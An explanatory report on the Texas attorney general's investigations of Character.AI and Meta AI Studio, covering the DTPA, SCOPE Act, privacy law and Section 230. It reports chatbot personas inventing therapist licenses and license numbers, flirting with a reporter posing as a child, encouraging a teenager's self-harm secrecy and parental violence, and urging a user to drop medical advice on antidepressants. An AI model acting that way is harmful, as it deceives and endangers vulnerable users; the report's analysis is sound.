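# Ken Paxton's investigations of Character.AI, Meta AI Studio and children's AI chatbots

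## The companies, their chatbots and the Texas attorney general's powers

Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general of Texas, opened two investigations into AI chatbots that children use. In December 2024, he announced an inquiry into how Character.AI, a chatbot company, and fourteen other companies, including Reddit, Instagram and Discord, handled minors' privacy and safety. In August 2025, he opened a second investigation into whether Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, Meta's tool for building chatbots, had passed their chatbots off as mental health care.

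Both investigations appear to be open in December 2026, though the evidence is thin. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the first as "under deliberation" in its entry *Attorney General of Texas opened investigation into Character.AI, Reddit, Instagram, Discord*, but tracker entries can become outdated. *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring of Texas technology cases up to late May 2026, includes a suit filed that month against Discord but none against Character.AI.

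The people and companies involved have changed more than the investigations have. Character.AI announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had entered Chapter 11, the US bankruptcy procedure in which a company keeps operating while it reorganizes or sells its assets under court supervision. Paxton ran for the US Senate and lost to the Democrat James Talarico in November 2026 (Radcliffe, *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough*, 2026). Voters also elected a Democrat, Nathan Johnson, as the next attorney general (Klibanoff, *Nathan Johnson wins Texas attorney general's office in big upset*, 2026). Johnson will decide whether to pursue or drop whatever Paxton leaves unfinished.

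### Personas on Character.AI and Meta AI Studio

Both products center on personas, which are chatbots with a set name and personality, often created by ordinary users. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) described Character.AI as a platform on which users "make digital personalities and simulate human conversations". Creating a character requires no programming. The user gives it a name, a greeting and a description, can add sample dialogue, and chooses whether to keep the character private, share it by link or publish it for anyone on the service to find.

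The author writes very little of what a persona tells people. The replies come from a language model, a program trained to continue text, which the company runs. At each turn, the company's system gives the model the author's description and the conversation so far, and the model generates the next message in character. If an author writes only "a calm therapist who listens" and a user asks the persona where it trained, the model may well reply with a university and a license number, because a therapist would have both. The author supplied neither, so it is hard to settle whose statement the false credential is, and much of the legal argument depends on the answer.

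Meta AI Studio, which Meta opened to the US public in July 2024, works much like Character.AI and runs on Meta's own models. Users can keep a persona private or publish it, and Instagram creators can build AI versions of themselves to answer followers' messages. The practical difference is that Meta places personas inside Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, which many teenagers already have, while Character.AI's users go to a separate app or website.

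Neither company closely reviews every persona before other people start talking to it. Fortune (2025) described a Character.AI persona named "Bestie Epstein", after the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Users had held more than 3,000 conversations with it by the time the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, found it. A bureau reporter told the chatbot that she was a child, and it kept flirting with her. Character.AI later removed the persona.

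Both companies store the conversations. Paxton's office announced the second investigation in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (2025), alleging that chatbots promise confidentiality while the terms of service allow the companies to log and track what users type and exploit it for targeted advertising and algorithm development.

Character.AI accepted American users aged 13 and over in 2024 and for most of 2025, relying on the birth dates they entered. Meta's minimum age for Instagram and Facebook was also 13, so both companies allowed teenagers on these services when Paxton opened his investigations. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several plaintiffs suing the company, told Fortune that this was a "good first step" but that the company had not explained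 how it would verify users' ages.

### From investigation to lawsuit

The attorney general's consumer protection division handles these cases. It relies mainly on the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), the state's general law against false, misleading or deceptive business conduct, which is part of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*. The other laws behind the December 2024 investigation add further duties, but cases usually proceed as they do under the DTPA.

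The division can start an investigation if it has reason to believe that a company is breaking the law, has broken it or is about to. It can also start one if it reasonably believes that it is in the public interest to find out whether anyone is doing so. This second ground is easy to meet, and no judge has to agree that the division has met it. The division can then require a company to file a written statement under oath, and can question people under oath.

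To get documents, the division issues a civil investigative demand (CID), a written order that comes before any lawsuit. A CID must identify the law and section under investigation, describe the requested classes of documents in reasonably specific terms, set a return date and name the officials who will see the material. The division can mail it to a company's head office in another state, and both companies have theirs in California.

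A company that objects to a civil investigative demand (CID) can ask a Texas district court to extend the deadline, narrow the demand or set it aside, but it must show good cause. It has to file the request before the return date or within 20 days of receiving the CID, whichever comes first. Otherwise it has to comply. If it refuses, the division can ask a court to enforce the demand, and defying the court's final order is contempt. Hiding, altering or destroying documents to avoid complying with a CID is a misdemeanor, punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, up to a year in jail, or both.

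The documents the company hands over stay largely out of public view. The attorney general's staff may not show them to outsiders without the company's consent unless a court orders it for good cause. Staff may use the documents in court to enforce the DTPA, but they must notify the company and get the judge's approval before presenting trade secrets. This is why a case like Character.AI's can begin with a prominent press release and then go months or years without public news. The division may be reading documents, negotiating or doing nothing during that time, so the lack of news is poor evidence of whether the case is progressing.

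If the division thinks it has found a violation, it can settle without a trial by accepting an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a written promise that is filed with a district court and needs the court's approval. The division may accept the promise only on the condition that the company pays back money it took unlawfully. The company admits nothing by signing, but if it later breaks the promise, the breach is prima facie evidence of a violation, which is enough to prove the violation unless the company rebuts it.

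The division's remaining option is to sue. It must normally contact the company at least seven days beforehand and tell it in general terms what it has allegedly done wrong. It can skip this step if it has good cause to believe that the company would evade service or destroy records, or that delay would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The division can sue even if the company stops the conduct after being contacted, so a chatbot company that removed every offending persona during the seven days could still face an injunction and penalties for the earlier period.

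An announced investigation therefore does not establish wrongdoing. The attorney general needs only a "possible violation" to issue a CID, and nobody outside the office has tested the evidence when the press release goes out. Paxton's August 2025 announcement accused the platforms of "potentially engaging in deceptive trade practices", although other sentences in it stated the deception as fact.

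### What the DTPA forbids and what the state must show

The Texas Legislature passed the DTPA in 1973. That bill also set up the consumer protection division, as Fincher and Davis (2016), a lawyer in private practice and a Texas deputy attorney general, recount. The core of the law is one sentence, which bans "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" in any kind of business. A list of 34 specific acts follows, many of them aimed at old-fashioned frauds such as turning back odometers. A few of them fit chatbots quite well:

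- representing that a service has approval, characteristics, uses or benefits that it lacks, or that a person has a status or affiliation that the person lacks;
- causing confusion about a service's source, approval or certification;
- representing that a service is of a particular standard or quality when it is of another;
- withholding information known at the time, in order to draw a consumer into a transaction that the consumer would otherwise have refused.

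According to *Texas*, a chapter in a legal reference work, the attorney general may sue under the general ban or under any listed act, so the state is not limited to the listed acts. When judges interpret the general ban, they are to follow, as far as possible, the list and the way federal courts and the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, have interpreted the similar federal law.

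A private consumer suing for deception must prove more than the state does. The consumer must identify an act on the list and show that they relied on it and that it caused economic loss or mental anguish. The provision that lets the state sue contains none of those conditions. To sue, the state needs reason to believe that the company has engaged in a deceptive practice, is doing so or is about to, and that a case would serve the public interest. It must then prove the deception at trial. In principle, Texas could win without showing that any child believed a chatbot was a psychologist. The state also generally does not have to prove intent, except for listed acts that include it, such as withholding information.

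With narrow exceptions, the DTPA does not cover claims for bodily injury, death or mental anguish. A state suit under this law has to be about what a company represented or concealed, even if people are worried about what happened to a child afterward. Kentucky took a similar approach when it sued Character.AI in January 2026. Its complaint contrasts the company's marketing, which invited people to "connect, learn, and tell stories", with a product that the state alleges is dangerous (Kentucky Attorney General, 2026).

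If Texas wins, the court can order the company to stop and to compensate identifiable people for actual damages, going back no more than two years before the suit. The judge or jury can also impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2140* cut the maximum from $20,000 in 2019. Holt's *H.B. No. 3081* proposed restoring the $20,000 maximum in 2025, but the cap is still $10,000. The law allows up to $250,000 more when a practice was calculated to take money or property from someone aged 65 or over, but it has no matching increase for children.

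The DTPA does not define a single "violation" for calculating penalties, so the total depends largely on how violations are counted. For example, if a hypothetical persona falsely claimed to be a licensed psychologist twice in each of 3,000 conversations with 600 Texans over a year, the count could be 600, 3,000 or 6,000 violations.

| One violation is... | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
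| the persona | 1 | $10,000 |
| each Texan who talked to it | 600 | $6 million |
| each conversation | 3,000 | $30 million |
| each false claim | 6,000 | $60 million |

The conduct is the same in every row, but the largest figure is 6,000 times the smallest. The figures are maximums, and the judge or jury must set the actual amount by weighing how serious the conduct was, any earlier violations, the amount needed to deter future ones, the economic effect on the company and whether the company knew it was breaking the law.

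Some juries accept large violation counts. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under that state's unfair practices law, at the maximum of $5,000 per violation, according to Crowell & Moring. That amounts to 75,000 violations, which would total $750 million at the Texas maximum of $10,000 each.

### The privacy team and the $1.4 billion Meta settlement

Paxton had built up the staff for such cases before turning to chatbots. On June 4, 2024, he launched a data privacy and security initiative with a new team inside the consumer protection division. AI was part of the plan from the start, as the Texas Tribune (2024) quoted him warning companies that "use artificial intelligence irresponsibly". The Katy News' *Attorney General Ken Paxton Launches Data Privacy and Security Initiative*, a reprint of the announcement, lists the laws the team would enforce: the state's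 new consumer privacy act, its laws on data brokers, identity theft and biometric data, the DTPA, and the federal laws on children's online privacy and health records.

The attorney general's powers were mostly old, but his office had more resources to use them. *How Texas strives to be US state privacy enforcement leader* quotes Emily Tabatabai, a privacy lawyer at Orrick, as saying that the office had received "an influx of new funding" and hired experienced lawyers. Paul Singer, who once led the consumer protection division, predicted that states like Texas would keep using their "bread and butter" deceptive trade practice authority alongside the newer privacy statutes. Texas had just sued General Motors under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA) over the sale of driving data.

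In a review of the team's first year, the Texas Attorney General reported that the office had investigated the data practices of more than 200 companies and received over 2,000 complaints through a new online portal. In September 2024 the office settled with a company over allegedly misleading claims about its healthcare AI, a case relevant to chatbots that claim medical credentials.

The largest early result came from a case that predated the team. In 2011 Facebook, now Meta, introduced a feature that suggested names for the people in users' photos. It ran facial recognition software on uploaded photos and recorded the geometry of the faces in them. A Texas law forbids companies from capturing such biometric identifiers without first informing people and getting their consent. Paxton sued under that law and the DTPA in February 2022, and in July 2024 his office announced that Meta would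 pay $1.4 billion over five years.

Meta announced in 2021 that it would shut the system down and delete more than a billion faceprints, but Texas still sued. *Texas Obtains $1.4B Settlement From Meta over Facial Recognition Data* (Torralva, 2024) reports that the two sides reached an agreement in principle in May 2024, just over a week before the trial was due to start in Harrison County. Mediation produced the deal and a local judge signed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Pay Record $1.4 Billion to End Texas Biometric Suit* (2024).

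Paxton's office called the $1.4 billion settlement with Meta the largest ever from an action by a single state. But Torralva points to a Texas case from January 1998, the month the state settled with the tobacco industry for more than $15 billion. Meta could afford the settlement. *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta must cough up a record $1.4 billion* (Lathan, 2024) compares it with the company's profit of $12.37 billion in the first three months of 2024. Meta said that it was pleased to resolve the matter and might build data centers in Texas. The precedent was more alarming for smaller companies, and Paxton's office cited the settlement in December 2024 when announcing its investigation of Character.AI.

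## December 2024: fifteen companies investigated under child-safety and privacy law

Paxton's office announced the first investigation on December 12, 2024. It named Character.AI, Reddit, Instagram and Discord but not the other eleven companies. The office relied on two laws that had taken effect that year. The Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment Act (SCOPE Act) gives certain online services duties toward users under 18. The Texas Data Privacy and Security Act (TDPSA) is the state's general consumer privacy law.

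The Texas Attorney General made one legal claim about chatbots, that the protections of both laws "extend to how minors interact with AI products", and gave no argument for it. The claim hardly matters for Reddit and Instagram, which are social networks. But the SCOPE Act case against Character.AI depends on the claim, and the wording of the Act makes the claim doubtful.

### The families' lawsuit

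Three days earlier, two Texas families had sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in federal court. Paxton's announcement did not mention the suit, but reporters immediately connected the two. Smalley's *Texas AG launches investigation into 15 tech companies* described Character.AI as the company behind a chatbot that had suggested a teenager kill his parents. The families' account, given below, remains an allegation; it was never tested at trial because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle, as Law360 reported.

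In *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2024), the first family describes J.F., a 17-year-old with autism who downloaded the app in April 2023, at 15. His parents had set his phone to block apps rated above 12+, but Character.AI was rated 12+ until July 2024. Over the next months he stopped talking, lost twenty pounds and attacked his mother when she took the phone away. She eventually found the chats. One persona had told him that it had cut itself and that "it felt good for a moment". Another talked him out of showing his own cuts to his parents. When he complained about limits on his screen time, a third suggested that killing one's parents was a reasonable response.

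The other child, B.R., was nine when an older child showed her the app. B.R. presumably overstated her age when she registered, and according to her mother, the app exposed her to sexualized conversations for almost two years.

The families sued for defective design, negligence and deceptive trade practices, among other things, and asked the court to take Character.AI offline until the company fixed the defects. They also accused the company of collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent, in breach of the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). They did not sue under the SCOPE Act, and they insisted that Character.AI "is not a social media product", a position that helped them but would hurt the state.

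Character.AI told Futurism that it was reviewing Paxton's announcement and welcomed working with regulators. On the day of the announcement, it promised a separate model for teenagers and controls that would give parents "insight into their child's experience". Google stressed that it was a separate company from Character.AI, but it had reportedly spent nearly $3 billion to rehire Character.AI's founders and license its technology (Michigan Public, 2024).

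Quite different groups supported Paxton's investigation. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, told Texas Scorecard that it backed it. The Center for Humane Technology (2024), a critic of the technology industry that was advising the families' lawyers, also supported the investigation.

### What the SCOPE Act requires

Most of the Act's duties concern a "known minor". A company must ask for a user's age before opening an account, though ordinary services do not have to check the answer. Anyone who registers an age under 18 is a known minor until their 18th birthday. A parent can also make a child a known minor by telling the company the child's real age.

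Under the text that the Texas Legislature passed, a company that the Act covers must do the following for known minors:

- collect only the personal information reasonably necessary to provide the service, and use it only for the purpose for which it was collected;
- refrain from sharing or selling that information, tracking precise location, showing targeted advertising or allowing purchases, unless a verified parent decides otherwise;
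- give verified parents tools to control privacy settings and to monitor and limit the child's time on the service;
- carry out a strategy to keep the child from seeing sexual material that is harmful to minors, and content that promotes suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, drug abuse, bullying or sexual exploitation;
- make a commercially reasonable effort to stop advertisers from targeting the child with products that are illegal for minors.

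The filtering strategy is by far the most demanding item. The company has to keep a list of material to block, run filters, maintain a database of the misspellings people use to evade them, and have humans check the results.

A separate rule requires any digital service to verify that every visitor is an adult if it knowingly publishes material of which more than a third is obscene or sexually harmful to minors.

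The attorney general's consumer protection division enforces the Act through the DTPA, so the penalties described earlier apply. Parents of an affected child can ask a court for an injunction or a declaration of their rights, but they cannot claim damages under the Act or bring a class action.

Paxton first used the Act in October 2024, when he sued TikTok for allegedly sharing minors' data. TikTok denied the allegations and pointed to existing safeguards such as Family Pairing, a parental feature. By then a federal judge had blocked the filtering duty, and the suit did not rely on it. *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (Douglas, 2026), a later appeals ruling on the Act, noted that the TikTok case involved none of the challenged provisions. The December announcement also left out the filtering duty, citing the Act's limits on sharing data and its provisions on parental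 tools.

### Whether a chatbot service falls under the Act

The Act defines a digital service provider as anyone who runs a website or app and decides why and how it handles users' personal information. Character.AI plainly does that. But apart from the age-verification rule, the Act applies only if the service also connects users so that they can "socially interact with other users", lets them create a public or semi-public profile, and lets them post content that other users can see.

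A published persona seems to satisfy the last condition, because one user writes it and others find it. A public page for its author would satisfy the profile condition. The social interaction condition is harder to meet, because a teenager talking to a persona is interacting with a language model, and the persona's author may never learn about the conversation. Texas would need to show that people on the service can interact with each other, for instance through comments or group chats with more than one human. It could also argue that writing a character for strangers is itself social, though that stretches the wording a good deal.

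Even then, Character.AI could claim the Act's exemption for services that mainly offer news, sports, commerce or content "primarily generated or selected by the digital service provider", if any chat or comment feature is incidental. The legislature presumably had publishers and shops in mind, but Character.AI's own model generates nearly all the text its users read. The company could argue that its content is mostly its own and that contact between users is incidental. The state would reply that chat is the whole product and so can hardly be incidental to it. That reply is weaker if "chat" in the exemption means chat between people.

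Small businesses, as the US Small Business Administration defined them on September 1, 2024, are also exempt. The agency sets a revenue or headcount limit for each industry, so a startup with many users could conceivably qualify. Character.AI would be less likely to qualify if Google's payment counted as revenue.

Meta has a much weaker argument that the Act doesn't cover its chatbots, because its personas are on Instagram, where users have profiles, post pictures and message one another. The Act therefore fits a chatbot on a social network better than it fits Character.AI, the only chatbot company that Paxton named.

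### The privacy act and the age of 13

The TDPSA has no social-interaction test. It covers businesses that operate in Texas or serve its residents and process personal data. It too exempts small businesses, though they still need consent to sell sensitive data. The difficulty is that the *Texas Data Privacy and Security Act* defines a "child" as someone under 13.

Under the TDPSA, personal data collected from a known child is sensitive, and companies must handle it as COPPA requires, which generally means first getting a parent's verifiable consent. A child is "known" if the company actually knows the child's age or wilfully disregards it. Paxton's announcement described the TDPSA as imposing strict consent requirements on companies that use "minors' personal data", which is right for children under 13, but teenagers get only the protections that adults get.

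Those protections still have some value in a chatbot case. People tell chatbots about their health diagnoses, religious beliefs and sexuality, and a company needs a person's consent to process data that reveals any of these. Accepting broad terms of use does not count as consent. The company must also write an assessment of the risks of processing sensitive data. The attorney general can demand to see it, which may make this the law's most useful provision for investigators.

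The TDPSA is more lenient than the DTPA. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and he must give a company 30 days' written notice of an alleged violation before suing. If the company fixes the problem within that time and documents the fix in a written statement, the state cannot sue. Otherwise the penalty is up to $7,500 per violation. On this reading, a company that had gathered children's data for years could avoid a TDPSA penalty by correcting its practices within 30 days of the notice.

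### A 15-year-old opens an account

If the SCOPE Act covers Character.AI, a 15-year-old in Texas who signed up in December 2024 and gave his real age would immediately be a known minor. The company could not sell him a subscription, show him targeted advertising or share his information unless a verified parent allowed it, and it would have to give his parents supervision tools. The Act also requires companies to filter what known minors see, but the court order suspended that duty.

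Under the TDPSA he is an ordinary consumer, so the company does not need his parents' consent. If he mentions that a doctor has diagnosed him with depression, the company needs consent to process that information, but he can give it himself.

The duties change considerably with the age a user types in:

| User | SCOPE Act, if it covers the service | TDPSA |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 15, registers as 15 | All known-minor duties | Same protections as an adult |
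| Aged 15, registers as 19 | No known-minor duties until a parent reports the real age or the company otherwise learns it | Same protections as an adult |
| Aged 11, registers as 19 | No known-minor duties until a parent reports the real age or the company otherwise learns it | COPPA rules, if the company knows or wilfully disregards the real age |

B.R.'s case resembles the last row. Her family alleges that both children told the chatbots they were minors. It is an open question whether a company counts as knowing a user's age once the user has told its chatbot, and a good deal of liability could depend on the answer.

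The families also allege that Character.AI used children's conversations to train its model. This may be Texas's strongest claim against the company under the SCOPE Act. Character.AI could answer that training was one of the purposes for which it collected the chats. Texas could then cite the Act's limit on collection, because a service can answer a teenager's message without keeping it to train a later model. Character.AI's best defense would probably be to show that it had removed everything linking the chats to a person, since the Act does not protect deidentified data.

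### The injunctions and the Fifth Circuit's ruling

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and NetChoice, trade groups whose members include Google and Meta, challenged the SCOPE Act on July 30, 2024. On August 30, two days before the Act took effect, a federal district court in Texas granted a preliminary injunction that blocked enforcement of only the duty to monitor and filter content while the case proceeded. The court found that the duty probably violated the First Amendment, was too vague and conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others.

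A second group sued that August: a student organization, a 16-year-old, an advertising agency and a man who posts about living with bipolar disorder. In *Response Brief for Appellees Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, et al*, their lawyers, Sieff, Gossett and colleagues (2025), called the Act "overt content-based censorship". On February 7, 2025, the district court sided with them. It blocked the filtering duty again and also blocked both advertising rules and age verification. Neither order blocked age registration, the limits on sharing data or the parental tools, so the parts of the Act that Paxton had cited against Character.AI stayed in force throughout.

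Texas appealed, and on July 24, 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled partly for each side. It voted two to one to keep the filtering duty blocked, relying only on Section 230 and leaving the First Amendment questions undecided.

Section 230, which dates from 1996, forbids treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. As Brown explains in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, if someone defames a neighbor on Facebook, the person who wrote the post is responsible, not Meta. Judge Dana Douglas, writing for the majority, asked what the Texas duty would make a company do. Section 230 bars a duty that necessarily requires a company to monitor, alter or remove other people's content, as a duty to filter plainly does.

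Texas had argued that it would punish companies only for lacking a proper filtering strategy, regardless of the harm a particular post did. Douglas answered that states could then rewrite any forbidden negligence claim as a statutory duty and get the same result. The court had earlier allowed Texas to require age checks on pornography sites, but this law controls what a site may show rather than who may enter it.

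The judges overturned the other injunction for different reasons. The students and their fellow plaintiffs do not run platforms, so the Act does not regulate them directly. To sue, they had to show that platforms would probably suppress the plaintiffs' posts or advertisements in response to the law. A YouTube executive had said that the company "may need to" moderate too broadly, but the judges found this too speculative. The plaintiffs accepted that they could no longer win on age verification because the Supreme Court had upheld a similar Texas law in 2025.

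The ruling revived the advertising and age-verification rules (Dinzeo, 2026, *Fifth Circuit revives parts of Texas youth online-safety law*), but the judges did not decide whether the advertising rules are constitutional. A platform bound by those rules could challenge them again, and Douglas left open whether the students could fix their own case.

Judge James Ho, dissenting in part, would have lifted the injunctions entirely. He argued that a platform that selects and ranks posts is speaking for itself, as a library does when it chooses books. He concluded that Section 230 does not apply because the Act "regulates curation, not publication". Douglas thought this would make Section 230 too easy to avoid, though she conceded that her reading might strengthen the complaint that it has become a "get-out-of-jail free card" for social media companies.

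CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said the decision stopped Texas from turning websites into "state censors" (CCIA's *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Reaffirms Bar on Restrictive Texas Internet Law* (2026)). NetChoice argued that parents should decide what their families see. Paxton's office did not immediately respond to Stempel of Reuters. In August, Texas asked the court to revisit the ruling. The petition repeated much of Ho's reasoning, according to MLex's *Texas asks US appeals court to revisit challenge to SCOPE Act* (2026). It appears to be still pending.

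### Text that the company's own model writes

Douglas and Ho disagreed about curation, but neither suggested that Section 230 protects a company's own speech. A chatbot's reply looks much more like a company's own speech than a ranked feed does. The families' lawyers had this in mind when they described Character.AI as an "information content provider" in its own right.

Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees that it would not protect a chatbot's maker, Brown reports. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a Supreme Court argument, observing that AI now "generates poetry" and "generates polemics" (GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*), though neither man's remarks bind a court.

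There is less case law. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes the trial courts as reaching varying conclusions, but it compares cases involving different uses of AI. In *Ryan v. X Corp.*, a platform used AI to moderate content and kept its Section 230 protection. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI had helped to write advertisements, and the court refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. These results are compatible, and *Bouck* is closer to Character.AI's situation. The court later dismissed *Bouck* under federal securities law, as *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) recounts.

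Lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson, one of the firms Law360 lists in the families' case, also see courts growing more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI at an early stage (Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026)). Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, was less sure. He told Fortune (2025) that courts tend to extend Section 230 as far as they can, which was why Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a bill, since blocked, to explicitly exclude AI from it.

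The Fifth Circuit's reasoning would probably bar Texas from requiring Character.AI to find and delete user-written personas whose descriptions promote anorexia, because that would regulate users' text. Requiring the company to stop its own model from recommending starvation is different, including in replies prompted by a user's description. In an earlier case, *A.B. v. Salesforce*, the Fifth Circuit held that a company can be liable for its own speech or conduct even if someone else's speech "exists somewhere upstream".

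Texas has a fair argument that Section 230 should not block the filtering duty for generated text, but that argument undermines the state's claim that the Act covers Character.AI at all. The more firmly Texas insists that the company writes the replies, the better the company fits the exemption for services that mainly generate their own content. If Texas instead stresses the users who write and share personas, coverage becomes easier to show, but Section 230 becomes a bigger obstacle. The state could try to hold both positions, since a service can be social in its design while its model generates most of the text, but it would need a sympathetic court. If Texas overcame Section 230, it would again face the First Amendment objections that the Fifth Circuit left undecided.

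The data and parental-tool duties avoid most of this because they do not require a company to judge anyone's words. Texas Policy Research's *Fifth Circuit Blocks Key SCOPE Act Provision*, a commentary that welcomed the ruling, counts them among the strongest parts of the Act. Whether they apply to Character.AI still depends on the social-interaction test. They would also do little about the conduct that alarmed the two families, because a company could protect a teenager's data while its chatbot told him that cutting felt good.

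## August 2025: Meta AI Studio and Character.AI investigated over mental health claims

Paxton's second investigation did not depend on whether a chatbot service connects its users. On August 18, 2025, the Texas Attorney General announced that the office had sent civil investigative demands (CIDs) to Meta and Character.AI over possible "deceptive trade practices". The announcement named no statute, but that phrase points to the Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), which covers any kind of business and protects adults as well as children. The office made three allegations:

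- chatbots impersonate licensed mental health professionals and invent qualifications;
- chatbots promise privacy, while the terms of service allow the companies to log conversations and exploit them commercially;
- the companies misleadingly market their platforms as mental health tools.

The office also mentioned its "existing investigation" of Character.AI under the SCOPE Act, so it still considered that one open after eight months.

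The announcement did not name any persona or quote any conversation. Its first two allegations closely match a complaint from two months earlier, the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025). The federation and 21 other groups sent it to the attorneys general of all 50 states and to the Federal Trade Commission.

Days before Paxton's investigation, Reuters revealed internal Meta rules that allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry, and Meta said that the passages were mistaken and that it had removed them, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI chatbot scrutiny intensifies* (2025). The rules also permitted false medical advice (Ticong, *Meta, Character.AI Accused of Misleading Kids With AI Tools 'Disguised as Therapy'*, 2025), which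 is closer to what Paxton was investigating.

### The companies' replies and their warnings

Both companies pointed to their warnings. Meta said it clearly labels its AIs and tells users that AI, not people, generates the responses, according to Engadget's *Texas AG to investigate Meta and Character.AI over 'misleading' mental health claims*. A Meta spokesperson told Hovland of Texas Scorecard that "these AIs aren't licensed professionals" and that Meta designs its models to send people to qualified professionals "when appropriate".

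Character.AI said that the characters its users create are fictional and "intended for entertainment". Every chat includes a disclaimer that the character is not a real person and that users should treat what it says as fiction. If a character's name includes "psychologist", "therapist", "doctor" or a similar term, the company adds a warning not to rely on it for professional advice. Character.AI had responded similarly earlier, when the American Psychological Association complained to the Federal Trade Commission about chatbots posing as psychologists, Futurism reported.

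In the federation's tests, Meta displayed a notice that AI generates the messages and that some may be "inaccurate or inappropriate", but it scrolled away after the first few messages and nothing replaced it. Character.AI's most popular therapist persona carried an extra, much more specific warning that it was "not a real person or licensed professional", but this also disappeared once the conversation was under way.

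Character.AI's general notice lasted longer than Meta's. In *No license required*, a report for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) found the notice below the text box in every text chat. So Character.AI warned its users better than Meta did, although the notice that stayed on screen didn't mention licenses.

### Invented licenses

Meta's assurance about referring people to professionals is hard to reconcile with 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists*, for which a reporter spent weeks talking to therapist personas on Meta AI Studio. The reporter told one persona, "I'm severely depressed", and asked whether it was licensed. It claimed to be a licensed psychologist with a doctorate and over ten years' experience, gave the license number LP94372 and offered to help verify it. Most of the therapist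 personas made up similar credentials when pressed.

The federation tried the most popular therapy persona on each platform. Meta's, called "therapyy", claimed licenses in New York, Maryland and Washington, DC, then in 33 more jurisdictions. It also supplied a verification link to a page that did not exist. Character.AI's "Therapist", which had 46 million interactions, claimed two counseling credentials. When asked for a license number, it replied that its code of ethics forbade sharing one.

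These claims are plainly false, and the DTPA's list of deceptive acts includes claiming an approval or status that one lacks. The harder part for Texas is attributing them to the companies, and one of the federation's tests helps a good deal with that. The tester created a "Trauma therapist" on Character.AI and specified in its description that it was unlicensed. When the tester asked for its license details, the persona claimed to be licensed in North Carolina and gave the number 5255. The state's social work board had no licensee with that number. (404 Media attributes this persona to Meta, but the complaint itself places it on Character.AI.)

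The false license can't have come from the persona's description, which said that the persona was not licensed. Character.AI could fairly object that the tester prompted the claim by writing "glad to see you are a licensed therapist", but a real patient might well write the same thing, and the company's model produced the license number.

Whether Section 230, the federal shield for content supplied by others, protects the company probably depends on which text Texas challenges:

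| Text | Who wrote it | Example | Section 230 protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, tagline or greeting | Usually the persona's creator | "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" | Likely |
| Reply that elaborates on the creator's text | Creator and model together | A "licensed" persona lists its degrees | Disputed |
| Reply that contradicts the creator's text | The company's model | An "unlicensed" persona gives a license number | Unlikely |

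Meta's position may be weaker even in the first row, because its studio automatically generates a name and tagline from the creator's description and offers alternatives. Some of the text that appears to be written by a user may therefore be Meta's own.

### The "Psychologist" persona

The best-known therapy persona on Character.AI was "Psychologist", described as "someone who helps with life difficulties". Sam Zaia, a psychology student in New Zealand, created it for himself because human therapy was too expensive and his friends were often busy. He shaped its answers using principles from his degree. *Young people turning to AI therapist bots* (Tidy, 2024) reported that it had exchanged 78 million messages in just over a year and was one of 475 personas with therapy-related names.

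Suppose a 14-year-old in Texas asks this persona whether it is a real psychologist, and it says yes. Tidy does not report such an exchange, but similar personas gave that answer in the tests. Zaia chose the persona's name, which arguably implies a qualification, but he did not write the answer. He had no evident wish to deceive anyone, and he told Tidy that he never intended other people to use the persona as a tool. That would not protect the company, because Texas generally doesn't have to prove intent.

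Character.AI would answer that the child had seen a disclaimer. In January 2024, every conversation started with a warning in red letters that "everything characters say is made up". This is a serious defense, because the warning is clear. But it is also general, and it comes before the child has asked anything. A child who then asks whether the psychologist is real has presumably not settled the matter by reading the warning, and the persona's specific answer removes the doubt that the warning was supposed to create.

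The model can also undermine the warning by acting as a therapist. Hengesbach and Winters describe a test in which one researcher posed as an adult who took antidepressants and disliked them. The researcher held one conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each of five popular Character.AI personas, four therapists and a psychiatrist. The personas urged caution at first about stopping the medication, but two eventually supported tapering off it and offered personalized plans. One therapist persona initially asked whether the user had talked to a doctor, but later suggested cutting the dose by 20 percent to start and then said, "Forget the professional advice for a moment."

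The tests show that a notice telling users not to rely on a persona can appear directly below a reply urging them to rely on it. But five conversations by one tester, who kept returning to the subject of stopping medication, can't show how often this happens. Hengesbach and Winters say their test was not a comprehensive review. Winters also signed the federation's complaint, so the two sets of tests are not fully independent.

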